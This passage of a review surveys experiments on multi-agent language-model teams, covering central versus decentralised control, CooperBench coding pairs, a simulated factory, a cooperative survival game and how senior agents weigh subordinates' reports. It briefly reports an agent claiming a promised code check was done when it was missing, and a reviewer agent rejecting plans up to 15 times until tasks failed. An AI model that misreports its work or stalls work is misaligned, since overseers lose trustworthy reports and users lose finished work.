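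Peng and colleagues tested 15 values of *d* on five sets of problems. The decentralised system draws on stored experience from earlier problems, and they tested one set with two versions of this experience, which makes six cases. An intermediate value had the highest average accuracy in five of the six. However, three of those five peaks involved little or no mixing of central and decentralised control, which weakens the evidence for combining them. One peak was at *d* = 0.5, where all the pieces go to the decentralised system, and two were at 0.0001 or 0.5001, where nearly all go to the central one. An intermediate value was also more likely to have the highest average by chance, because 13 of the 15 values were intermediate.

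Two of the problem sets show the pattern clearly. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, and SMFR is the share-price task described above, here with two investors per problem.

| *d* | How the system handles the request | BBH | SMFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole, central | 0.217 | 0.243 |
| 0.0001 | Small pieces, nearly all central | 0.750 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | Small pieces, all decentralised | 0.883 | 0.344 |
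| 0.5001 | Larger pieces, nearly all central | 0.747 | 0.365 |
| 0.9999 | Larger pieces, nearly all decentralised | 0.887 | 0.295 |
| 1 | Whole, decentralised | 0.953 | 0.042 |

Comparing only the two ends of the range suggests that control has a very large effect, but in opposite directions on BBH and SMFR. Moving to the decentralised system raises accuracy from 0.217 to 0.953 on BBH and lowers it from 0.243 to 0.042 on SMFR.

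Going from *d* = 0 to 0.0001 leaves almost all the work with the central system, but accuracy on BBH rises by 53 points because a coordinator now splits the request first. With the size of the pieces held constant, replacing central with decentralised control adds 13 or 14 points on BBH and subtracts about 7 on SMFR. These effects still have opposite signs, but they are much smaller than the difference between the end rows. On SMFR, the decentralised agents seem to struggle mainly when no one has split the request for them.

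Peng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and caution that their results don't show that mixing the two systems causes the gains. Splitting up the task may contribute, but they can't isolate its effect because how the system does the work and combines the answers also changes. Splitting also adds computation, since each piece goes through one of the systems separately.

The two ends are separate pieces of software with their own instructions and limits, so they differ in more than who decides. In five of the six cases, the stored experience came from other BBH problems, which may have helped the decentralised system on BBH in particular. But on a set of general knowledge questions, experience from the same kind of question was associated with a lower score at *d* = 1 (0.643 instead of 0.841). The lower score is the average of only two runs, which were 36 points apart.

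### A factory whose machines can refuse work

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, changed the rules of authority in a simulated factory. Their benchmark, DESBench, has a plant divided into five areas, which together contain 12 cells of machines. An agent manages each part. Jobs arrive, machines break down and queues fill up, so one agent's decision can block another's later. The factory and its jobs stay the same under four sets of rules:

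- **Centralised:** the plant's agent sends each job straight to a cell, which can't refuse.
- **Hierarchical:** the plant chooses an area, the area chooses a cell, and the cell must accept. Problems go back up the chain.
- **Bidding** (which Wang and colleagues call heterarchical): the cells bid for jobs and can refuse a contract, with a mediator settling conflicts.
- **Local autonomy** (holonic): the cells can refuse jobs, and an area tries to find another cell before it turns to the plant.

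Each run had ten jobs. The figures below are averages over 30 runs with one of the two software frameworks that Wang and colleagues used.

| Rules | Jobs finished, GPT-5.4 | Jobs finished, Gemini-3-Flash | Total lateness, GPT-5.4 | Messages, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 10.0 | 255.6 | 118 |
| Hierarchical | 9.2 | 9.7 | 156.9 | 115 |
| Bidding | 10.0 | 9.8 | 154.0 | 471 |
| Local autonomy | 2.8 | 9.0 | 30.7 | 90 |

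No set of rules was best at everything. The centralised factory finished nearly all its jobs but was the slowest. The hierarchy was faster but left slightly more work undone. With GPT-5.4, bidding finished every job with about as little lateness as the hierarchy, but needed four times as many messages.

Local autonomy has the lowest lateness only because the measure excludes jobs that the factory never finishes. With GPT-5.4, 93% of these runs ended early, typically because the factory had stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for lateness, but they still credit local autonomy with the best compliance with energy and capacity limits, which they attribute to cautious local decisions. The simpler explanation is that an idle factory breaks few limits. With Gemini-3-Flash, the factory finished 9.0 jobs under the same rules and had 51 violations, compared with 33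 violations under central control.

The right to refuse work can't be the whole problem, since cells could also refuse under bidding and the factory still finished its jobs. The difference may be that under bidding, a mediator made sure some cell took the job after a refusal, while under local autonomy each area first had to find a solution for itself. Gemini's agents mostly managed this and GPT-5.4's didn't, although GPT-5.4 had done well under the other rules. A staged test that used only one of these models would give very different results for local autonomy depending on which model it used.

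### Where the experiments agree and where they clash

Across the experiments, no structure performs best everywhere, and changing the model can reverse the ranking. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) reports an extreme reversal. The study compared seven teams modelled on historical governments, all running on the same software. In the team based on Tang China, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision before six ministries carry it out. On a benchmark of 23 office and research tasks, this team had the highest score of the seven with MiniMax M2.5 (88.2%) and the lowest with Gemini 2.5 Flash (27.2%). With a third model, Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans as many as 15 times in a row, and most tasks ran out of steps.

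Fei and colleagues tested each combination once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also didn't match computing budgets. With MiniMax, the Tang team used about ten times as many tokens per task as the single agent it beat. On a second benchmark with 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst structures was between 8 and 12 points, compared with about 60 on the first.

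In both Dochkina's pilot and Kim and colleagues' study, agents without a leader did well when they could read one another's work and poorly when they couldn't, as one would expect from the theory of decentralised decisions. The two studies still seem to contradict each other on the value of an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams did about as well as centralised ones, while Dochkina's two most decentralised protocols did much worse than the Coordinator. But these groups had very different information. Kim and colleagues' decentralised agents read one another's arguments over several rounds of debate, whereas agents under Dochkina's Shared protocol saw nothing of the current work. That makes them closer to Kim and colleagues' independent agents, which also did badly.

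Kim and colleagues also appear to disagree with Peng and colleagues about dividing a task. Kim and colleagues found that dividing the work in Minecraft hurt performance badly, while Peng and colleagues found that splitting up share-price problems helped, even though those problems also have steps that depend on one another. The budget may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues made the agents share a fixed amount of computation, so each division left less for every part, whereas Peng and colleagues gave each piece its own run. The Minecraft pieces also included unnecessary work, such as checking an inventory that every agent could see, whereas looking up a price is a necessary step in a share-price problem.

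Few of these experiments reach the top stage of a staged test, where the agents choose their own structure. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) comes closer. It compares a series of groups, from designed to self-organised, at equal budgets. The self-organising group spent about two thirds of its tokens on coordination. The study could not confirm that emergent structures outperformed its reference, pass@n, which usually counts a problem as solved if any of *n* separate attempts succeeds. That is a demanding standard, because in practice someone still has to recognise the right attempt. Designed groups did exceed it, but only when the comparison used their own, smaller budget.

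The structures that emerged also depended on the model. In one recorded task, each agent held private facts. Agents running on Qwen3.8-27B were free to organise themselves in any way the rules allowed, and they chose something close to an orchestrator. They gave their reading budget to one agent, which posted an analysis within six steps. Agents running on two other models passed single facts around.

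## Tests that separate cooperation from individual ability

A team's final score doesn't show whether its members were too weak for the task or worked together badly. To tell the two apart, a tester can measure how well the same models perform alone, or use a task in which everything except the cooperation stays fixed.

### The same work alone and in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with two on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two features to the same program. In the solo setting, one agent writes both. In the cooperative setting, two agents each receive the description of one feature and work on their own copy of the program, which their partner can't see. The agents can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds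 only if every test passes.

The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, so they know the features are compatible. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines, but they overlap. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own separate solutions to the two features conflicted.

| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by a pair | Pair's successes as a share of the single agent's |
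|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |

A team's score is a poor guide to its members' individual ability. MiniMax-M2 pairs did about as well as Qwen3-Coder pairs, but MiniMax-M2 solved far more tasks alone than Qwen3-Coder did. Testing only pairs would have missed how much MiniMax-M2's performance fell when it worked with a partner.

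The gap between the two settings still isn't a pure measure of cooperation. According to the CooperBench documentation, the solo agent has perfect information about both features. It also never has to merge its work with code it hasn't seen. The pair could close some of the gap by sending each other their full descriptions, so part of it reflects a failure to share information and part reflects working in separate copies of the code.

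A later version of the paper by Khatua and colleagues reports that pairs of the best models still fail about half of the tasks where each agent can complete its own feature alone. It also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. The humans can't have lost more than ten percentage points by working in pairs, since at best they would have solved every task alone. Working in separate copies therefore doesn't have to lower the success rate much.

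According to Khatua and colleagues, *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also found that models capable of doing a task alone did worse when they had to collaborate on it.

Larger groups did worse still. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may come from having more features to complete. If each extra agent added one feature, and features failed independently at a constant rate, success would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The observed drop is larger, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another's work.

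### What went wrong between the agents

Khatua and colleagues reran the agent pairs without letting them exchange messages and found no significant difference in success. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, although agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps on them.

The messages were still useful. Before any automatic repair of conflicts, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The benchmark then tries to repair conflicts, first by keeping both agents' changes and then with a small language model. For the silent pairs, this software could fix most of the conflicts that the pairs that exchanged messages had avoided, so the scoring hides a real but limited cooperative skill.

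The agents were better at agreeing on where to work than on what to write. In one task, both had to extend a function that groups items, such as users by city. One was to add an option to distinguish capital letters, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers. The first agent correctly stated that the capitals option should be off by default. The second later said it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

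To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs closely and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent hears what its partner is doing but carries on as if the partner weren't doing it.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent doesn't do what it promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged program.
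- **Communication (26%):** the agents fail to exchange what they need. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a case of failed expectation between two agents. One agent warned its partner that their code would conflict if both added a certain section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

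The percentages are rough, since they come from 50 runs and depend on the researchers' judgement. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the failures may occur because developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify. This wariness is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on such claims. Successful pairs reduced the need for trust by agreeing on specifics, such as exactly which lines each would edit.

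### Newer models and shared code

The first results cover models from 2025. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported a rerun of nearly all the tasks with GPT-5.5, in which the agents could also share code.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two peers with a shared code repository | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and a shared scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

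The peers' disadvantage shrank from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to about 5, and a pair with a leader did better than one agent. A smaller CooperBench run on 50 tasks suggests that these gains did not come from better teamwork by the newer model. In that run, GPT-5.5 pairs that could only send messages solved 13 tasks, or 26%, close to GPT-5's original result. One agent solved 24, peers with a shared repository 28 and the led team 31. The led team solved 15 without its scratchpad and 20 without its task list.

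Being able to exchange code therefore seems to have helped much more than any improvement in how the agents talk. The comparison with GPT-5 is loose because the agent software and conflict handling had also changed.

The peers also scored higher than the single agent in the small run, but lower in the full run. CooperBench (2026), in a summary of the 50-task results, treats differences of about 7 points as noise. The summary also shows that the software around the model affects the results. With a different agent program, one agent solved 28 of 50 tasks and the peers solved 20 of 48.

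Sharing code created a new kind of failure. In 32% of the full run's peer pairs, both agents submitted identical changes. Each had copied the other's work, so the pair kept a solution to one feature and lost the other. The led team avoided this because the lead combined the two parts, but this made the lead a single point of failure. When the led team failed, the merged program usually didn't run.

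CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) identifies failures of cooperation more directly, by counting a feature as lost through coordination if a single agent gets it right and the team breaks it. In tests on 28 pairs of features, agents that worked in parallel on separate pieces lost features this way in 7 pairs, while agents that worked one after another, each starting from the previous agent's finished code, lost none. The second method resembles Dochkina's Sequential protocol, which also did well by letting agents read finished work.

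An earlier experiment in the same series tried to prevent a typical failure of the sequential teams, in which the second agent broke the first agent's feature. The researchers required each agent to leave a small test that later agents had to keep passing. On 14 tasks where this failure was common, successes rose from 5 to 8. On another 14 tasks without it, successes fell from 9 to 8, probably because writing the tests took effort. These samples are small, and the researchers ran each condition once. Another of their changes seemed to raise success to 60% on 10 pairs, but a run on 20 pairs gave 40%. The evidence for the added test is a little better because all three extra successes were on tasks where the earlier failure was the kind the test was meant to prevent.

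### Separate rewards for the task and for coordination

A tester can score coordination separately within a team instead of comparing the team with a single agent. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this in ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, trade, make tools and fight. Agents earn a base reward for ordinary progress and a coordination reward for achievements that need more than one agent.

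Some coordination tasks are synchronous, meaning two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. COOP2, an earlier benchmark that Tessera and colleagues cite, also has agents collect resources simultaneously or push blocks. ALEM varies the timing and the number of agents between episodes, so agents can't rely on a fixed routine.

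The 13 language models averaged about 6% of the maximum total reward. The table shows results at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum for each kind of reward.

| Team | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Three copies of Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Three copies of Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
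| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 earned twice as much base reward as the smaller Gemma model but less than half as much coordination reward. The two rewards aren't fully independent, since a team can't build something together until it has collected the materials. But this dependence can't explain GPT-5.4's low coordination reward, because the Gemma team earned more coordination reward with less base reward.

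GPT-5.4 also traded more than any other model, averaging 49 trades to Gemini's 29. A tester who only counted helpful acts, much as Tool-RoCo's CT counts recruitment and release, would have ranked GPT-5.4 as the better cooperator.

Raising ALEM's difficulty setting leaves the map unchanged but demands larger groups, quicker handovers and more specialisation. This isolates coordination better than changing the task at the same time. However, the models' average total score was about 6% at all three levels. Tessera and colleagues think that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter. Similar scores at every stage of a test can therefore mean that the models are near the bottom of the scale throughout, rather than that the stages are equally hard.

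Removing messages had a large effect here:

| Model | Coordination reward, with messages → without | Base reward, with messages → without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 → 5.3 | 13.8 → 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 8.3 |

The messages seem to have helped mainly with coordination, whereas reducing the models' reasoning lowered both rewards. Gemini used 36% of its messages to arrange timing, compared with 22% for Gemma. This may explain why removing messages hurt teams in ALEM but made no difference in CooperBench. A timing message such as "Strike the rock on turn nine" is short and complete, but two programmers who can't see each other's code have much more to explain. CooperBench also automatically repairs some of the damage when pairs can't communicate, while ALEM doesn't repair a missed turn.

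Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that mixed different models. All six earned less coordination reward than the same models averaged when playing with copies of themselves. The average shortfall was 3.3 points, while base reward rose by 1.1 points. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model's success with its own copies may overstate how well it will work with different models.

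### Agreeing without a discussion

Copies of the same model can cooperate very well when the problem is simple. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had two to six robots cross a grid, each to a different goal. The team's score is the number of steps until the last robot arrives. Each robot's model ranks the goals, and the robots exchange these rankings once. If several robots choose the same goal, each model separately names the robot that should get it.

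For example, suppose Alice and Bob both want goal G. Alice is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H. Bob is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If Alice takes G, Bob needs 8 steps to reach H, so the team finishes in 8. If Bob takes G, the team finishes in 5. The researchers give both models the same payoffs, which include a penalty for disagreeing:

| | Bob's model names Alice | Bob's model names Bob |
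|---|---|---|
| **Alice's model names Alice** | −8 | −10 |
| **Alice's model names Bob** | −11 | −5 |

The best choice is for both to name Bob, even though Alice is closer to G.

The trials produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven models agreed in the first round of more than 90% of their conflicts, with Gemma 4 12B reaching 99.0%. Llama 3.1 8B agreed in only 60.6%. Most conflicts involved two robots, and two models choosing at random would agree half the time.

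These small models did much better than the programming pairs because they had far less to work out. Each received the whole map and the exact payoffs, and only had to name one robot, usually out of two. The prompt also told the models that their partners were identical to them, and the researchers used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time. The prompts for two robots in a conflict differed only in which robot was answering, so to agree, a model mostly had to give the same answer whether it was speaking for Alice or for Bob. To do that, it must be consistent and sometimes yield, but it doesn't have to tell a partner anything or predict one unlike itself.

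Agreement alone also proves little, because a rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number produces perfect agreement without any reasoning. Sinishaw and colleagues therefore compared the models with that rule, starting from the same rankings. On average, each of the seven models finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner than the rule, so the choices they agreed on were also useful.

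Individual ability still affected the final result. Qwen2.5-VL teams reached agreement in 95.9% of conflicts, but the model's poor initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts as Gemma's, and the teams took longer to finish. This effect is visible because the study reports agreement, the quality of the agreed choice and finishing time separately.

The robots also started with the same information, which removes one of the main difficulties of teamwork. A "hidden-profile" test restores that difficulty by giving each agent private facts that the group must combine to find the right answer. If one agent succeeds when given all the facts but the group fails, the likely cause is how the group shared or used them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups in Anthropic's tests of this kind didn't reliably combine the decisive private evidence.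 Chu and Shen's small models had similar trouble when they exchanged estimates instead of the facts behind them.

### How a senior agent uses its subordinates' reports

An orchestrator needs a different skill, judging what other agents tell it. A team's score measures this poorly because strong workers can make up for a weak orchestrator, as Kim and colleagues found. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the subordinates' reports in advance. They change one property of the reports, keep the rest of the case the same and see how the senior agent's decision changes. They ran eight models through more than 12,000 episodes based on real cases from three institutions.

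In the first, the senior agent is a judge writing a ruling on a US Supreme Court case. The researchers put a false procedural fact into one side's argument, such as the wrong outcome in the lower court, and left the official record correct. The judges repeated the error as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. They may have checked the record, or they may have already known these public cases from their training. They explicitly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings under the basic instructions, and in 25% when the instructions spelled out the judge's duties.

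The second setting is peer review at an academic conference. An area chair reads a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and makes a recommendation. A program chair then decides. Three vague reviews argue against the conference's real decision on the paper, and one detailed review supports it. The program chair followed the vague majority in 20% of cases with Claude Opus 5 and in 71% with GLM-5.3. The average for the eight models was 48%.

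A model that sides with the majority may have reached the same view from the paper itself, so Xie and colleagues also showed the models the paper without any reviews. In that test, the models disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time on average, so the vague majority accounts for about 17 of the 48 points. Claude Opus 5 followed the majority no more often than its own reading of the paper would predict, but GLM-5.3 followed it 47 points more often than its own reading would.

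Telling the chairs to judge the arguments for themselves lowered the average from 48% to 28%. But it also lowered, from 99% to 91%, how often they followed a majority that had written detailed reviews and agreed with the real decision. The instruction may have made the chairs more inclined to disagree in general, as well as more careful.

In the third setting, the senior agent reports evidence to a parliamentary committee. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the claims it cited were missing both limitations the witness had attached, such as a small sample. This measure is less certain because three human readers disagreed widely about when a limitation was missing.

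The models' ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on an index of general capability but last on the three duties combined. But the subordinates in these tests can't answer questions or revise their reports, so the results cover how a senior agent judges finished work, not how it manages a team.

### Whether good cooperation implies autonomy

These tests measure fairly directly how well agents arrange who edits what, act at the right moment, settle on compatible choices and judge other agents' reports. The evidence on whether agents keep promises is more limited because it comes mainly from 50 failed runs. None of the tests measures whether an agent can choose a suitable partner or tell when to dismiss one, decisions that Tool-RoCo's highest setting adds.

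An agent can have all the measured skills without much autonomy. In CooperBench, a pair with a leader beat a pair of equals, and agents lost the fewest features when the designer made them work in a fixed order. An agent that builds carefully on another agent's code is cooperating well even if it did not choose when or with whom it worked.

ALEM shows how much this skill can depend on instructions. At the hardest setting, Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% of the coordination reward when the prompt explained the coordination rules and pointed out which targets needed teamwork, but 0.7% when the prompt gave only the rules of the original game. No agent could have guessed some of the missing rules, but the result still shows that a model can cooperate on request without being able to recognise when cooperation is needed.

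The peer-review test comes closest to measuring exercised autonomy, because it compares what an agent decides with and without the influence of others. The program chairs were free to overrule the area chairs, but under the basic instructions they agreed with them in 933 of 944 cases, so there is little sign that they used the autonomy they were granted. Yet a chair that ignored every review would look perfectly independent on this measure and would cooperate poorly. When the reviews were evenly split, the models moved towards the side with the more detailed arguments, whichever side that was. Being open to good arguments makes an agent less independent but better at cooperating.

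## How to check that the steps measure autonomy

The single grade from a staged test means little unless the settings have a stable order and the gaps between them are larger than chance would produce. The tester also has to show that autonomy explains the order, because difficulty or skill with tools could sort models in the same way.

### Whether each step implies the ones before it

School arithmetic comes close to an ideal staged test. Pupils who can do long division can nearly always multiply, and those who can multiply can nearly always add. Statisticians call this pattern a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a step also passes every earlier one. With four pass-or-fail steps, only five of the 16 possible records fit: no passes, or passes on the first one, two, three or four steps. The number of steps a pupil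 passes therefore shows which ones they passed.

Real data rarely fit perfectly. The coefficient of reproducibility measures how close they come:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors ÷ entries

An error is an entry that would have to change for a record to fit. Researchers commonly accept a coefficient of 0.90 or more.

Tool-RoCo's win marks give 12 records, one for each model on each task. The table lists the marks in the published order of settings, from centralised to self-organised cooperation, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

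| Model | Cabinet | Pack | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1000 | 0000 | 1000 |
| GPT-5-mini | **0100** | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| GPT-5 | **1101** | **1101** | 1100 |

The three records in bold break the order. Each would fit if one entry were changed, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/48, or 0.94.

That is above the usual threshold, but the coefficient tends to be high on any test where most models pass the easy steps and fail the hard ones. Guessing the most common result in each setting, without a scale, gets 39 of the 48 entries right. Ten of the 12 records have failures in both of the last two settings, so they provide no evidence about which is harder. The other two, GPT-5's records in Cabinet and Pack, both contradict the published order. Swapping the last two settings would make both records fit and raise the coefficient to 0.98. Two records are too few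 to establish a new order, but the win marks provide no evidence for the published order of these settings.

GPT-5 may have recovered in the last setting because fewer arms were in each other's way. A tester could check this by recording which robots GPT-5 activated on each turn, then having the software activate the same robots on the same turns in new decentralised runs. If GPT-5 did as well in those runs, the smaller team would be enough to explain its recovery.

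The pass mark can also affect whether results form a scale. In Wang and colleagues' simulated factory, GPT-5.4 finished an average of 9.8 jobs out of ten under central control, 9.2 under a hierarchy, 10.0 under bidding and 2.8 under local autonomy. A pass mark of nine jobs gives the record 1110, which fits a scale, but a pass mark of 9.5 gives 1010, which doesn't fit because the model fails under a hierarchy and then passes under bidding.

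Even a perfect Guttman scale wouldn't show what the steps measure. Packing jobs with five, ten and twenty items would probably form one, but it wouldn't be a scale of autonomy.

### Two switches instead of four steps

Tool-RoCo's settings also form a two-by-two experiment. One switch gives each robot its own model, and the other makes the robots callable as tools. The table shows how these switches affected GPT-5's execution validity, the percentage of its tool calls that worked.

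| Task | One model: robots not callable → callable | Separate models: robots not callable → callable |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 75.90 → 86.36 | 21.17 → 30.00 |
| Pack | 51.61 → 72.09 | 36.91 → 83.67 |
| Sort | 85.54 → 98.37 | 70.00 → 53.68 |

Making the robots callable raised execution validity in five of the six comparisons, by 14 points on average. Splitting control among separate models lowered it in five of the six, by 29 points on average. Zhang and colleagues treat both changes as steps towards greater autonomy and difficulty, but the changes mostly had opposite effects on execution validity. The fourth setting can be easier than the third because it combines split control with callable robots.

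The effect of callable robots also depends on the task. With separate models, callable robots led to a gain of 47 points in Pack and a loss of 16 in Sort. The gain in Pack fits the crowding hypothesis. In Sort, a robot that starts alone may waste calls on cubes beyond its reach. GPT-4.1 with separate models followed the same pattern, rising from 13% to 40% in Pack and falling from 39% to 32% in Sort. GPT-5-mini's execution validity fell in both tasks.

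The switches aren't completely clean, because they also change how much each model sees and how many robots start active.

### What five runs can establish

Each of Tool-RoCo's win marks summarises five runs. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* runs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If all five runs fail, *p* and the standard error are both 0, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Its error bars were too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

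An exact 95% interval avoids the problem. After *n* failures and no successes, its upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For five failures in five runs, the exact upper limit is 52%, so the team could still succeed about half the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is often wider than necessary, but the Wilson upper limit is still 43%. The exact limit would fall below 10% only after 36 failures in a row.

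Comparing two settings is no easier. Suppose a model succeeds in four of five runs in one setting and one of five in another. Even if the settings were equally hard, five successes in ten runs would be split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time.

Scores on larger tests also vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks, in which single-run scores differed by up to 6 points.

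### Comparing arrangements that should be equal

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, devised a way to measure how much of a difference between arrangements is noise. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 agents 100 customer-service tasks from an online shop, with two attempts at each. If the first attempt failed, the software stored its last three tool calls. They then compared three arrangements:

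- **No coordination:** nothing reads the stored calls.
- **Summary:** the agent receives a summary of the stored failures before it starts.
- **Warning:** the software adds a warning whenever the agent repeats a stored call.

On the first attempt the store is empty, so all three arrangements should perform equally well. Any gap between them is an estimate of the noise floor, which a real improvement has to exceed. The comparison is paired by task.

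In the first full run, the summary arrangement beat the warning arrangement by 18 points on the first attempt, when neither mechanism had any input yet. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.012 after correction for multiple comparisons). In a second full run, the summary arrangement was 3 points behind. The cleanest comparison, between no coordination and warnings, gave a gap of 10 points in the first run and 0 in the second. The average was 5, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

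Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten gains reported in eight papers on multi-agent coordination. Seven were below 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were larger. They stress that the comparison doesn't refute the papers, which used other models and tasks. The noise floor also varied in their own smaller tests. It was about zero for Haiku on airline tasks, but gaps reached 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the shop tasks. Testers therefore need to measure the floor for their own model and benchmark.

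They also calculated how many tasks a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference when the baseline success rate is 50%:

| Difference to detect | Tasks per arrangement, independent samples | Tasks per arrangement, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

By this standard, the gaps of at most 5 points between Kim and colleagues' centralised and decentralised teams are very hard to tell from noise. CooperBench's 10-point advantage for pairs with a leader over pairs of peers is more reliable, because each arrangement had about 640 tasks.

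Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend a separate score for attempts where coordination could have helped. In their experiment, these were second attempts at tasks that had failed the first time. They detected no benefit from either mechanism, though only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison had different outcomes. A staged test could likewise judge recruitment only in runs where the active robot lacks something a partner could supply.

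### Able to recruit, inclined to recruit or told to recruit

A model that activates a partner has shown that it can do so. It may have done so because it is inclined to recruit when help would be useful, or just because it was following its prompt. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes whether a study has tested and ruled out alternative explanations, such as compliance with instructions. This matters for cooperation because prompts can have large effects, as they did on Gemma's coordination in ALEM.

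Animal researchers partly solve this by including problems that don't require help. In *Chimpanzees Recruit the Best Collaborators*, Melis, Hare and Tomasello let chimpanzees decide whether to bring in a partner. The chimpanzees did so only when the problem required two animals. In a second study, the chimpanzees chose the more effective of two partners, based on their experience with each the day before.

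Pigs behaved differently in a similar experiment. In *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding*, McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues (2025) tested pigs that had learned to lift a log in pairs to get food. Each pig could open a door to let in a familiar partner, and the pigs did so in every condition. A tester who counted only door openings would have concluded that they were very good at recruiting partners.

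Tests with a partner who can't help are harder to interpret. In *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, keas, a species of parrot, could choose between two platforms that each took two birds to operate. They showed no preference for the platform where their partner could reach its rope over the one where it couldn't. They may not have understood the partner's role or how the rope worked. With a language model, a tester can ask in a separate conversation whether Bob could reach the loaf.

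*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, applies a similar idea without counting calls. The grader judges whether the structure of the task justifies the number of helpers, and the grading instructions list redundant helpers as a failure. This is more informative than a count, but it relies on the grader's judgement.

### Looking for coordination in the agents' behaviour

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for self-organisation in the pattern of agents' actions instead. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten always made the same guess, the total would be a multiple of ten, so some agents have to behave differently from others to reach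 a target such as 53.

Riedl's method divides the information that two agents' actions, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together.

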